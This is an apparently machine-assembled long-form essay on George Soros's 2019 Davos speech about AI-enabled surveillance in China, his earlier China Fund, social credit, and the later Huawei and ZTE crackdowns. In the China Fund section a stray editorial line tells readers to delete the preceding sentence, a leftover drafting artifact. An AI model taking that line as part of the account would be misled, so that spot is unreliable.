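# George Soros's 2019 Davos warning that AI gives repressive regimes instruments of control

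## Soros, China and the surveillance debate before January 2019

On 24 January 2019, the investor and philanthropist George Soros gave a dinner speech alongside the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2019), he warned that artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, gives repressive governments a built-in advantage over open societies. He called the new tools for monitoring and sorting people "instruments of control". He focused on China, using its social credit system as his main example, and asked the United States to crack down on two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, Huawei and ZTE. By then, Soros had dealt with the Chinese state since 1986, and American and European politicians had spent part of 2018 attacking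 Chinese surveillance.

Soros, born in Budapest in 1930 to a Jewish family, was thirteen when Germany occupied Hungary and began deporting Jews to extermination camps. His father found false papers and hiding places for the family, and most of them survived. Soros left after the Soviet occupation, reached England in 1947 and studied at the London School of Economics, where the philosopher Karl Popper became his mentor. He moved to the United States in 1956 and made a fortune running a hedge fund. In 1979 he started the Open Society Fund, the first part of what became the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network to which he has given more than $32 billion.

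The name comes from Popper's 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Soros uses "open society" as shorthand for a society governed by law rather than by one person, in which the state exists to protect human rights and individual freedom. He leaves elections out of this definition, which is mostly about what a state may do to a person, though he says elsewhere in the speech that he wanted everyone to have a vote. On this view, the danger of a government file on every citizen depends a good deal on whether a court can restrain the officials who hold it.

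### The China Fund

In 1984 Soros set up a foundation jointly with the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, then under communist control. It paid for amateur theatres, sociological research and summer schools, supplied photocopiers to libraries, and did far better than he had hoped. He tried to copy it in China. According to his book *Underwriting Democracy* (1991), he made contact through the writer Liang Heng in the spring of 1986, and the Hungarian foundation invited eighteen Chinese economists to study market reforms in Hungary and Yugoslavia. During the visit he proposed a Chinese foundation to Chen Yizi, who ran a new Chinese think tank on economic reform. Bao Tong, the policy secretary of the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang, approved it immediately, and the China Fund opened in October 1986.

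The fund made 40 grants in its first year, from more than 200 applications, and 209 in its second, from more than 2,000. Opponents of radical reform compiled a dossier that named Soros as a CIA agent. Bao answered with material on Soros's other foundations, including one in Moscow, which the Soviet head of state openly supported. A high party council still decided to close the fund. Zhao intervened and saved it, but Chen had to resign as co-chairman, and a new host organisation took over, whose chairman turned out to be a senior security official. Soros didn't know the reason for the change but welcomed it, because he thought Chen had been steering too much money to his own institute. Applicants had a better idea of the reason and began to stay away. Eventually a Chinese grantee told Soros who was running the fund. He used Zhao's fall from power in the spring of 1989 as his excuse to close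 it, shortly before the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square that June.

Soros then heard from Chen, who had escaped abroad, that the charges against Zhao included treason for letting the foundation operate. Soros wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, to deny any link with the CIA and offered to travel to China to clear his name. A party digest printed the letter, which he took as a sign that the charge had lapsed. Chinascope relays a second-hand report that the public security minister told party officials in July 1989 that Zhao was a CIA agent, and cited Zhao's contacts with the Soros fund as evidence.

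Most of this is Soros's own account. The best outside check comes from Alex Joske, an Australian analyst who wrote a 2022 book on the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to a review by Ku (2023), *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, Joske identifies the fund's new host as a front for the ministry. In an interview with Lee, *How China’s state security controls its narrative in the West*, Joske said that an undercover vice-minister oversaw the takeover, and credited Soros with talking about it openly. Ku's statement that the fund "was not shut down" seems to conflict with Soros's account.

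[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]

Both versions can be right, because the security service kept the fund running and gained standing from its link with Soros before he withdrew his money. Washington Times columnist Miles Yu (2016) says the Beijing office closed in May 1989.

Soros has explained the failure in two ways. In 1991 he wrote that China had no independent intelligentsia, so the people he relied on were loyal to a party faction. In 2019 he put more weight on the Chinese custom that a grant bound giver and receiver to each other permanently. Neither explanation involves technology. The security service captured the fund with a dossier, a front organisation and a change of chairman, without the machine learning that Soros later said tilts the balance towards such regimes.

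He mostly kept his philanthropy out of China afterwards. In a New York talk, available on video as Asia Society's *Why George Soros Considers Himself 'Typhoid Mary' in China*, he compared himself to Typhoid Mary, the cook who infected the households she served, because the political police would look harder at anyone he helped. Relations soured further in January 2016, when he said in Davos that the Chinese economy could hardly avoid a "hard landing", an abrupt slump. State newspapers warned him against betting against the currency, as Cendrowski reported in *China Goes After George Soros* (2016).

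### The Davos speech of 2018

A year before the AI warning, Soros's main targets in Davos were American technology companies. In his *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2018), he attacked Facebook and Google as "IT monopolies", meaning technology companies that dominate their markets and hold vast amounts of personal data. He argued that social media companies exploit the social environment, much as mining companies exploit the physical one, and that they engineer addiction and lead people to give up their autonomy. News coverage focused on this criticism, as in DW's *Soros in stark warning against US tech giants* (2018). He expected regulation and taxation, led by the European Union, to break the companies' dominance.

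Soros also feared that there "could be an alliance" between authoritarian states and the IT monopolies, which would join corporate surveillance to state surveillance and might produce "a web of totalitarian control". He expected this to happen first in Russia and China. He said Chinese technology companies were already a match for the American ones and had the protection of Xi Jinping, China's leader, while American companies were tempted to compromise themselves to enter those markets. He saw the danger in who held the data, and the text mentions AI only once, in a remark about driverless cars. When Soros quoted the passage a year later, he changed "there could be an alliance" to "an alliance is emerging".

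His advice on China changed more. In 2018 he called the outlook for the next twenty years bleak because the Chinese officials who believed in open society had reached retirement age and Xi was building a new system of patronage. He still thought it important to embed China in the institutions of global governance, because that might help avoid a world war. By January 2019 he had given up this view, and he blamed Xi's behaviour for the change.

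### Social credit as it stood in January 2019

The social credit system grew out of lending. China's central bank opened a national database of personal loan records in 2006, when banks knew little about most borrowers. In 2013 the Communist Party's Central Committee included a line in a long reform decision promising a system "to commend honesty and punish dishonesty". According to China Leadership Monitor, hardly anyone noticed until seven months later, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). In *Credit Will Speak* (2014), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Yin presented the plan as an answer to fake products, unsafe food and under-the-table deals.

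The plan covers government, business, social life and the courts. The State Council wanted to have basic laws and standards, credit records covering all of society, and working rewards and punishments by 2020. Ministries and industries were to keep files on the companies and people they dealt with. China Daily (2014) reported that they would be able to share these files through a code based on each person's identity card number or each organisation's number. Agencies could then offer simpler procedures to those with good records, and bar serious offenders from a market or blacklist them.

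Much of the document concerns businesses and officials, with long passages on drug safety, tax, public tenders and unpaid wages. But the State Council also wanted a record for every person in the country, with special attention to professions such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and news workers. It proposed rewards for people who report breaches of trust. Its online blacklists were to cover "rumourmongering" as well as fraud, with limits on internet use as a penalty. The party can decide what counts as a rumour, so this is a political power, and it gives some support to Soros's reading of the system.

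The State Council, China's cabinet, added detail to the design in two further documents. Its *Guiding Opinions concerning Establishing and Perfecting Incentives for Promise-keeping* (2016) called for joint punishment, in which an offence recorded by one agency brings penalties from others. In December of that year, it issued guidelines on individual credit records, which were to be based on real-name registration (State Council, 2016).

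By January 2019, China's social credit system was a patchwork of local and national schemes. Several dozen cities and districts were running pilots, and some scored their residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, each adult started with 1,000 points, gained more for acts such as volunteering and lost them for traffic offences. The harshest penalties came from a separate national list. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court had published the names of people who could pay a court-ordered debt but did not, and those listed could not buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. In May 2018 the authorities extended travel bans to other misconduct, such as smoking on a high-speed train.

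Foreign reports often confused these schemes with Sesame Credit, a commercial score that Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched in 2015. Users opted in, and a high score let them rent a bicycle or book a hotel without a deposit. It was a loyalty scheme as much as a credit rating, and the central bank declined to license it as a credit bureau. But the court shared its blacklist with the company, and defaulters lost points. This arrangement came closer than anything else then in operation to the alliance of state and IT monopoly that Soros had described in 2018.

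Criticism abroad had already begun. In September 2018 the European Parliament rejected the public naming and shaming of people on blacklists, according to Asia Times (2019) in its coverage of Soros's speech. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, thought the system was probably a greater threat to civil liberties than any private scheme.

### Pence, ZTE and Huawei

The American government had also taken up the subject. Vice President Mike Pence addressed it in *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (2018), a speech he gave on 4 October 2018 at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said that China had built an unparalleled surveillance state, often with the help of American technology, and that by 2020 its rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He also said that as many as one million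 Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, were in camps in the Xinjiang region, a subject Soros did not mention in his own speech three months later.

Pence called the system the "Social Credit Score" and quoted its official blueprint as a promise to let the trustworthy "roam everywhere under heaven". The English translation of the 2014 plan puts this more drily, saying that people who keep trust are to benefit and people who break it are to "meet with difficulty at every step". The threat is much the same in both versions, but the plan describes many separate files, ratings and blacklists rather than a single score. A fellow of the Hudson Institute thought Pence's speech looked like the biggest shift in relations with China since Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971.

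This new hostility extended to Huawei and ZTE, which were competing to build 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. American officials feared that Beijing could use the companies' equipment to spy on other countries or disrupt their communications. In *George Soros at Davos* (2019), Laursen labeled Soros's remarks on the two companies "Trojan Telecoms".

ZTE had already come close to collapse. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff involved, and barred American companies from selling to it for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within weeks it halted its main operations. President Donald Trump, who was in trade talks with Xi, then pressed for a way to lift the ban. In June the department settled for a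 $1 billion fine, a further $400 million held in escrow, new management and outside compliance monitors, and in July it lifted the ban. Many in Congress thought this far too lenient. In August Congress passed a defence act that barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment, starting a year later.

On 1 December 2018, Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused Meng, a daughter of the company's founder, of misleading banks about Huawei's business in Iran. On the day of her arrest, Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires and agreed on a ninety-day truce in their trade war. Soros complained at Davos that Washington was letting ZTE and Huawei "off lightly". The complaint fitted ZTE better than Huawei, because Meng was on bail and fighting extradition when he spoke.

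## What Soros argued on 24 January 2019

Soros gave his warning at his annual dinner in Davos, with reporters in the room. To reach Chinese readers too, his press office sent out transcripts in both English and Chinese while he was still speaking, according to Quartz's *George Soros says Xi Jinping is the world's “most dangerous opponent”*. The English text that Soros posted on his site is the fullest version. Its argument starts with personal data, moves to the companies that hold it, and ends with a contest between kinds of government.

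### From a database to a built-in advantage

Soros predicted that all the fast-growing information about a person would go into one central database, as the basis of China's social credit system. Algorithms would use it to decide whether the person threatened the one-party state, and the person would be treated accordingly. He said the system was "not yet fully operational" but that it was clear where it was heading. He named no agency, database or algorithm, and his only support was a remark that he had learned a lot in the past year about the shape of control in China.

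The State Council's 2014 plan gives the forecast some support. It called for a record on every person and for agencies to share their files, but not for a program that measures loyalty. Two months before the speech, Horsley argued in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the penalties rested on published legal standards, and that people who had never borrowed, run a business or broken the law were unlikely to be in the database. Horsley also thought that nobody could rule out a future political score built on opaque algorithms. Soros's forecast was therefore possible, but he was far more certain of it than the evidence allowed.

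He next claimed that tools of this kind help authoritarian rulers and are "a mortal threat" to open societies. He supported this mainly by definition. Authoritarian regimes use whatever instruments they have to stay in power, while the state in an open society exists to protect individual freedom, so a system that sorts people by loyalty serves an authoritarian regime but would ruin an open society. This argument is adequate if the danger is that a democratic government will use the tools on its own citizens, but it doesn't explain why a Chinese database would endanger people in France.

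Soros never separated these two dangers, though some of his remarks concerned the second. He said authoritarian regimes were multiplying and, in the worst case, would learn from each other how to oppress their people. He also said China wanted to set the rules of the digital economy by dominating the developing world with its platforms. He gave no example of a government that had bought Chinese instruments of control.

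He then said that open societies have to regulate the firms that make instruments of control, whereas authoritarian states can declare them "national champions", companies that the state favours and protects. He credited this treatment with helping some Chinese state-owned companies catch up with the multinational giants and even overtake them. This is the closest he came to describing a mechanism, and he did not name the companies. His emphasis on state ownership is also odd, because the technology magazine Wired, in its report on the speech, placed much of China's leading AI work in companies such as Alibaba and the search engine Baidu, and the state owns neither. His 2018 speech made the point better by identifying the champions as Chinese IT companies under Xi's protection.

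Soros's 2019 remarks on regulation fit somewhat awkwardly with those he had made in 2018, when he looked forward to European regulators breaking the power of Facebook and Google. He now treated the duty to regulate as a handicap for open societies, although he did not suggest that they should regulate less.

At the end of the speech, Soros said his key point was that the combination of repressive regimes with IT monopolies gives those regimes a built-in advantage. Earlier he had said that the instruments themselves, as AI develops them, give an inherent advantage. These are different claims. If the advantage lies in the technology, every repressive government that acquires it benefits, and open societies can do little except slow its spread. An advantage that comes from a partnership between states and companies depends on politics, and other governments can refuse to do business with the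 partners. Soros seems to have believed both claims. His evidence for the partnership was his own misquoted warning from 2018, so he was citing a guess as if it were an observation.

He also left unclear what the advantage would help its holders do. Pooled data may help a ruler stay in power, and state favour may help a company win markets, but neither is enough to show that open societies will lose their freedom. Soros traced his concern to his childhood in occupied Hungary, where he learned how much the type of regime matters. That experience is a good reason to care about the question, but it is not evidence about whether machine learning favours dictators.

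### Why he singled out Xi

Soros called Xi the most dangerous opponent of open societies because, he said, China was the wealthiest, strongest and most developed in machine learning and AI among authoritarian states. He did not say that China led the world in AI or compare it with the United States. Wired and Laursen both mentioned Beijing's aim of leading the field by 2030, which Soros had not mentioned.

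The ranking is therefore about China's capabilities. Soros also addressed Xi's intentions, saying that Xi wanted the one-party state to "reign supreme" and had declared his hostility to open society, though Soros did not quote any declaration. He added that Xi was not alone, and put Vladimir Putin's Russia first among the other enemies.

Soros found social credit "frightening and abhorrent", but he conceded that some Chinese people liked it. He said it gave them information and services they had not had before and could protect law-abiding citizens against "enemies of the state". Wilhelm, in *Why China's ‘Orwellian’ Social Credit Scheme Enjoys Domestic Support*, also took its popularity seriously. Soros called its popularity unfortunate but did not discuss it further. He probably should have, because he went on to name the Chinese people as the main source of hope, and a system that many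 of them welcome is harder for them to resist.

He returned to social credit in his closing lines, saying it would give Xi "total control over the people" if it became operational. He didn't explain how collecting records would lead to total control.

### What he wanted done

Soros first asked people to recognize the danger, and said this was why he was speaking. He then called on supporters of open society to form an alliance. He said the task could not be left to governments, because even well-meaning ones put the freedom of their own citizens ahead of individual freedom in general. Most of his later proposals nonetheless called for action by the American government or by people inside China.

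Soros wanted outsiders to distinguish sharply between Xi and the Chinese people, and he placed particular hope in China's business community and political elite. Unnamed China experts had told him of a Confucian tradition in which the emperor's advisers speak out against bad decisions, even at the risk of exile or execution. He thought he saw this tradition in Beidaihe, the seaside resort where party leaders gather each summer. Leaders at the 2018 gathering were rumoured to have disapproved of Xi's personality cult and the end of presidential term limits. Soros admitted that there was no official account of the meeting, that the limits had stayed abolished, and that Xi might rule for life.

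His hopes for business depended on the economy. He described an unspoken bargain in which the Chinese accept the party's rule in return for rising living standards, and he saw "clear indications" of a broad economic decline that might break that bargain. Chandler and Barrett (2019) reported in *At Davos, a Tale of Two Chinas* that China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, was in Davos that week to tell Western investors and politicians the opposite. Official figures put China's growth in 2018 at 6.6 per cent, the slowest in almost three decades, but the economy was still far from contracting.

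Soros also attacked the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and roads abroad. He said it served Chinese interests through loans and the bribery of foreign officials. He cited a port in Sri Lanka that China took over when it drew too little traffic to cover its debt, and said that Malaysia and other countries were now resisting.

Soros wanted a more careful policy on China from Washington. He praised Pence's October 2018 speech as "seminal" and gave Matt Pottinger, the Asia adviser on the National Security Council, much of the credit for the new approach. But he thought that calling China a "strategic rival" was too simple, and that the policy did not make clear whether America wanted fairer competition or complete separation. He asked Trump to stop fighting a trade war with "practically the whole world" and concentrate on China. He feared that Trump would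 instead make concessions to Beijing, declare victory and go back to attacking American allies. By September 2019, the Publishers Weekly reviewer of *In Defense of Open Society* (2019), the book in which Soros reprinted the speech, thought events had undermined this prediction.

Soros's most specific demand was for a crackdown on ZTE and Huawei. If they came to dominate 5G, he said, they would be an "unacceptable security risk for the rest of the world". He gave no evidence about their equipment and did not say what a crackdown should involve, although Washington had by then used a chip ban, a ban on federal purchases and a criminal case against one or other of them. The demand fits only loosely with the rest of the speech, which was mainly about a state using data to control its own people. The fear about 5G concerned other countries' networks, and banning Huawei antennas in Europe would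 not remove any data from Chinese databases.

Soros's long-term dream was a treaty like the "United Nations Treaty" that followed the Second World War, by which he presumably meant the UN Charter. It would end the conflict between the United States and China and let open societies flourish, but he did not describe its terms. Wired called the idea a technology-minded treaty with common standards for human rights, which is much more than Soros had said. Very little of his programme deals with AI. He said in passing that open societies need to regulate the makers of instruments of control, but he proposed no rules for them, no limits on selling surveillance tools abroad and no restraints on democratic governments' use of such tools at home.

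### Tensions in the argument, and a missing case

Soros said that the world was already in "a Cold War that threatens to turn into a hot one", but that "the two cyber-superpowers" could cooperate more if Xi and Trump were both out of power. An American election could remove Trump, but Soros had just explained why Xi might stay for life. He had also given up on embedding China in global institutions, yet he ended the speech by imagining a treaty like the one that created the United Nations. The most charitable reading is that he wanted to put pressure on China first and reach a settlement later with a different Chinese leader, though he did not explain how the pressure would lead to a settlement.

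Soros called the advantage AI gives repressive regimes inherent, but he expected a weak economy and a dissenting elite to hold Xi back. These claims don't contradict each other outright, since a real advantage can be outweighed, but they make the words "mortal threat" look too strong. They also conflict in practice, because a system that finds threats to the one-party state would presumably start with officials and business people who criticise its leader. Soros's hope therefore makes sense only while the system is unfinished. The speech would have been more coherent if he had said that there was limited time to act, but he said instead that the desire for freedom can't be repressed forever.

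The largest gap in the speech is that Soros did not mention Xinjiang or the Uyghurs. In February 2018, eleven months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) reported that police in Xinjiang were pooling personal data in a program that flagged people as potential threats, and that the authorities had detained some of them without trial. This was very close to what Soros predicted for social credit, and it was already happening. He almost certainly knew about Xinjiang, since the Pence speech he admired had discussed the camps in language that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ranked among the toughest ever from an American official.

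By omitting Xinjiang, Soros left out his best evidence and directed his audience's attention to the wrong system. Xinjiang was a working example of a state that gathers data, lets a program pick out suspects and acts on the result. It would have given less support to his warning about alliances with IT monopolies, because a repressive government could evidently build such a system without one. According to Human Rights Watch, the supplier was a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor.

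### The other versions of the speech

Soros adapted the speech into an article for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. The article leaves out national champions, IT monopolies and "total control". It keeps the claim that AI gives repressive regimes an inherent advantage, and moves it to the second sentence. The argument is simpler but harder to defend, because the omitted passages contained most of his explanation of where the advantage comes from.

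In Davos, Soros had said that the information "is going to be consolidated", without saying by whom. In the article he wrote that "Xi is trying to consolidate" it, which turned a forecast into an accusation about what Xi was already doing. He now wanted Washington to crack down "harshly" on ZTE and Huawei. He also named Zhu Rongji, a former premier, among the retired leaders who had reportedly voiced the criticisms at Beidaihe. This weakens his case for hope, since he had said that a new elite was taking up the Confucian tradition, and Zhu belonged to the old one. A shortened German translation, Soros (2019), in *Gefährliche neue Welt*, changed the opening "inherent advantage" to an immense one, which describes the advantage's size rather than its source.

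Press quotations also differ from the posted text. In Bloomberg's *Soros Warns China Uses Algos to Find Threats to One-Party Rule*, Soros says AI creates an inherent advantage "of totalitarian regimes over open societies". Laursen and the South China Morning Post also have "totalitarian", but the posted text has "authoritarian regimes". Soros distinguished the two words, saying that authoritarian regimes will become totalitarian if they succeed. The Irish Times' *George Soros attacks Chinese president Xi* (2019), a Financial Times report, quotes him on "expensive loans" to Belt and Road countries. The posted text has only "loans", as does Miller's BBC report, *China's Xi Jinping 'most dangerous' to free societies, says George Soros*. Laursen quotes a jibe about Facebook's profits that is not in the posted text, and Joshi (2019), in *Soros calls China's Xi 'most dangerous' foe of free societies*,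 also reports a call to rein in the American technology giants. Soros may have left his script or taken questions, or reporters may have worked from an earlier draft.

Some of the coverage altered Soros's meaning. Bloomberg's headline said China was already using the algorithms that he expected in the future. Joshi mentioned facial recognition as background and then gave Soros's prediction about algorithms, but the South China Morning Post's wording makes Soros seem to predict what the facial recognition system will do. The posted text does not mention facial recognition. Wired merged two of his sentences, so "they" in "they pose a mortal threat" appears to refer to the regimes, although he meant the instruments.

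Soros repeated his claim about technology when he returned to Davos in 2022. According to Euronews (2022), he said that AI was "particularly good at producing instruments of control", which helped repressive governments and hurt free ones. He added that the Covid-19 pandemic had made such instruments look legitimate because they were useful against the virus.

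## How Beijing and others responded, and what happened to Huawei and ZTE

China's foreign ministry dismissed the speech the next day, 25 January 2019. When reporters at the regular briefing in Beijing asked about Soros's comments on Xi, spokeswoman Hua Chunying called them meaningless and not worth refuting. She then criticized Soros in remarks that news agencies translated differently.

According to Reuters, Hua hoped that "the relevant American" would "correct his attitude" and stop being short-sighted about China's development. AFP's *Beijing dismisses Soros' anti-China remarks as 'meaningless'* (2019) has "the relevant people on the US side" instead. Chinese nouns usually don't show number, so a translator has to choose between singular and plural. In the Reuters version Hua scolded one private citizen, while in AFP's she could also have meant American officials. Asia Times printed a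 third translation, in which she also accused Soros of calling white black.

AFP also quoted Hua contrasting those who open doors and build roads with those who shut doors and put up walls, a line Reuters left out. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President 'Most Dangerous Enemy' of Free Societies* describes this as a dig at Trump's planned wall on the Mexican border. The roads probably referred to the Belt and Road Initiative, which Soros had attacked at length, so this was the closest she came to answering him on substance.

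Hua does not mention AI, the central database or social credit in any of these versions. She could have defended the system, since Reuters noted in the same report that some experts thought it might help against fraud and unsafe food. The ministry refused to argue, and neither denied nor confirmed Soros's forecast. Her tone was fairly routine. A day earlier she had told Canada to "correct its mistake" by releasing Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, according to *The Weekly Press Review* (2019) of the Swiss Embassy in China.

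Vice-President Wang Qishan gave China's main address in Davos on 23 January, the day before Soros spoke. Chandler and Barrett contrasted the two speeches as opposite visions of China's future. Wang defended the economy and rejected "the policies of the strong bullying the weak", a thinly veiled criticism of Trump. The state news agency Xinhua quoted several people in Davos praising him, including the chief content officer of Forbes, who called the speech "encouraging and thoughtful".

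MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, described a much cooler reception for Beijing. In its newsletter *Venezuela’s Guaido appeals to China to switch sides* (2019), named after the lead story, MERICS said that Beijing had sent its largest delegation ever to Davos and still struggled to convince the audience. Xi had presented himself there in 2017 as a champion of free trade, and MERICS thought that too few of his promised reforms had followed.

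Chinese publications attacked Soros more harshly in later years, but over other matters. In September 2021 the party-run tabloid Global Times called him a "global economic terrorist" and accused him of backing the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to Proto Thema's *China: George Soros is a global economic terrorist* (2021). He had published articles that summer warning investors about Xi's China.

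After Soros's 2022 Davos speech, Yang and Sun wrote an opinion piece for the Namibian newspaper New Era, *On Soros’ hostilities toward China*, that attributed his hostility to greed and to his setbacks in China. They dated his criticism of the country from the second half of 2021, omitting his 2019 speech, and did not mention surveillance or machine learning. A companion text in New Era, *On Soros’ hostilities towards China*, listed the setbacks as a stumble in Hong Kong in 1998 and a failed attempt on Chinese financial markets in 2011.

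### Reactions outside China

Commentators elsewhere were more interested in who was speaking than in his argument about AI. MERICS thought the attack was significant because investors often keep quiet about repression in China, or deny it, to protect their money there. But Soros had less to lose than most of the people at his dinner, because he had closed his philanthropy in China thirty years earlier and had already quarrelled with the state press over the currency.

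The newsletter *The China backlash gathers force* (Goldkorn, 2019) put the speech first in a list of signs that academics, politicians and business people were turning against the Communist Party. Asia Times went further and called Soros the first well-known international figure to make such a scathing attack on China and its leader. That claim is hard to accept because the same article discusses Pence's speech, which made many of the same points three months earlier.

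Soros's agreement with the Trump administration surprised people more. Chandler and Barrett described a "remarkable alignment" between Trump and a man whom American conservatives had long treated as a bogeyman. The Financial Times, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Soros Warns Against AI Promoted Surveillance and Authoritarianism* (2019), reported that Soros credited the administration with "a coherent policy" towards China. He and Trump agreed more about the problem China posed than about how to respond, since Soros wanted Trump to stop fighting American allies over trade.

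Wired was one of the few outlets to treat the speech mainly as a warning about AI, and pointed out that Soros was far from the first to give one. Elon Musk often did, Henry Kissinger had called in 2018 for a US government commission on the risks, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told shareholders that AI could be used to manipulate people. Canada and France were planning an international group to study how AI changes societies. But Soros made a narrower claim than most of these, about which kind of government gains from the technology, and Wired did not assess whether he was right.

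Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, asked Arthur Ding of National Chengchi University in Taiwan for his view. Ding agreed that China uses a lot of technology for social control, but saw Soros's concerns as a natural result of the difference between the Chinese and Western political systems. That difference may explain why a liberal would object to China's system, but it doesn't show whether the objection is sound, and Ding's view doesn't address Soros's claim that the tools endanger open societies elsewhere. The same report quotes Jeremy Daum of the blog China Law Translate on how social credit links people's digital records, but Daum wrote it in December 2017, so it was not a reply to Soros.

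Few named critics seem to have answered the speech directly. *20190124索羅斯在世界經濟論壇演講(Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum)* (Taimocracy, 2019), a blog post, translates it into Chinese and argues that it contradicts itself. Soros said that his Chinese friends thought hierarchically and respected high office, and that China had no tradition of voting. He then placed his hopes in the Chinese people, especially an elite loyal to Confucian tradition. The blogger did not see how Soros could separate the party from the people on those terms.

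The objection is only partly right. A Confucian adviser who rebukes the emperor accepts the hierarchy and still restrains him, so respect for office and dissent can go together. But the emperor keeps his power even when he takes good advice. Even if Soros's elite had succeeded, it might have given China a more cautious ruler without giving anyone the legal protection that defines an open society.

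### Huawei and ZTE after the speech

On 28 January 2019, four days after Soros asked for a crackdown, the US Justice Department unsealed two indictments of Huawei. Prosecutors in Brooklyn accused the company and Meng of bank fraud and of breaking sanctions on Iran. Prosecutors in Seattle accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets about a phone-testing robot from T-Mobile.

The timing was a coincidence, because the Seattle grand jury had returned its indictment on 16 January and the American warrant for Meng's arrest dated from August 2018. Members of Congress from both parties had just introduced bills to ban sales of American chips to Chinese telecoms companies that broke US sanctions or export laws. Reuters mentioned these bills in its report on Hua's reply and said China had called them "hysteria".

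Huawei's most serious setback came on 15 May 2019, when the Commerce Department announced that it was adding the company and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that required American companies to get a licence before selling to them. The department gave the alleged sanctions offences as its main reason. It did not add ZTE, which was still bound by its 2018 settlement, so Washington treated the two companies quite differently even though Soros had named them together.

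Trump then did some of what Soros had feared. He had already said that he might intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal, and after meeting Xi in Osaka in June 2019 he said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei. The Commerce Department issued some licences. In 2020, however, it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, which cut the company off from its main chipmaker, TSMC in Taiwan. Meng went home in September 2021 after reaching an agreement with prosecutors, who later dropped the charges against her but continued the case against Huawei.

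In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, formally declared Huawei and ZTE threats to national security, which barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on their equipment. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from either company for sale in the United States.

Britain moved more slowly and gave a different reason. In January 2020, a year after the speech, the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed this in July, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordering operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers said the new American chip controls had made Huawei's supplies too unreliable for British security officials to vouch for. British officials had already warned operators against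 using ZTE equipment in April 2018.

The European Union was considering restrictions within days of the speech. MERICS reported in February 2019 that officials might bring 5G networks under EU cybersecurity law, which could shut out suppliers suspected of spying. The institute pointed to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. This legal argument has little to do with AI, but it is stronger than any Soros had offered, because it gives a reason to distrust the equipment even if nobody has found a backdoor in it.

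For years the European Union let national governments decide whether to restrict Huawei and ZTE, and they made very different choices. In June 2023 the European Commission said the two companies posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, and it backed the countries that had restricted them. In 2024 Germany agreed with its operators to remove Chinese components from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the Commission proposed making the removal of high-risk suppliers compulsory across the union, which required the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

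Huawei suffered badly and then recovered. In the week of Soros's speech, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, was already warning some of its 180,000 staff of layoffs. Revenue kept growing until 2020, then fell by more than a quarter in 2021 as the phone business ran out of advanced chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2024 its revenue was about 860 billion yuan, close to the 2020 record, and it was still the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Goldkorn had rightly predicted in January 2019 that Huawei would probably remain a global force whatever Washington and its allies did.

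The crackdown kept Huawei out of a number of rich countries' networks, roughly as Soros had asked, but the company survived. The crackdown may also have sped up China's development of AI chips, which he would not have wanted. Huawei spent heavily on designing its own chips, and its Ascend processors became the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's for running AI. China would no doubt have wanted such chips anyway, but the American controls gave Huawei a captive market for them and a strong reason to develop them quickly.

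There is no evidence that Soros's speech caused any of these measures. Governments acted because of sanctions cases, fear of espionage and doubts about supplies, and several had begun before he spoke. Australia had barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in August 2018. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the camera maker Hikvision, the facial-recognition company SenseTime and other Chinese firms for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. This was the American measure closest to Soros's warning about AI as an instrument of control, but it did not target Huawei or ZTE.

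### Soros's later statements

Soros returned to Huawei in a Wall Street Journal article in September 2019. He praised the Trump administration's China policy as its greatest foreign achievement, but worried that Trump would trade it away by taking Huawei off the Entity List in return for a deal with Xi. He asked Congress to prevent this and supported an amendment that would have limited the president's power to remove the company from the list. He was much more specific than he had been in Davos, naming both the measure he wanted to protect and the people who could protect it.

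He also wrote that his interest in defeating Xi Jinping's China went beyond American national interests, and cited his Davos warning about social credit as the reason. Yang and Sun later quoted him as being "more interested in defeating China today" than in the interests of the United States. Their version omits Xi's name and so loses the distinction Soros had insisted on between the leader and the country.

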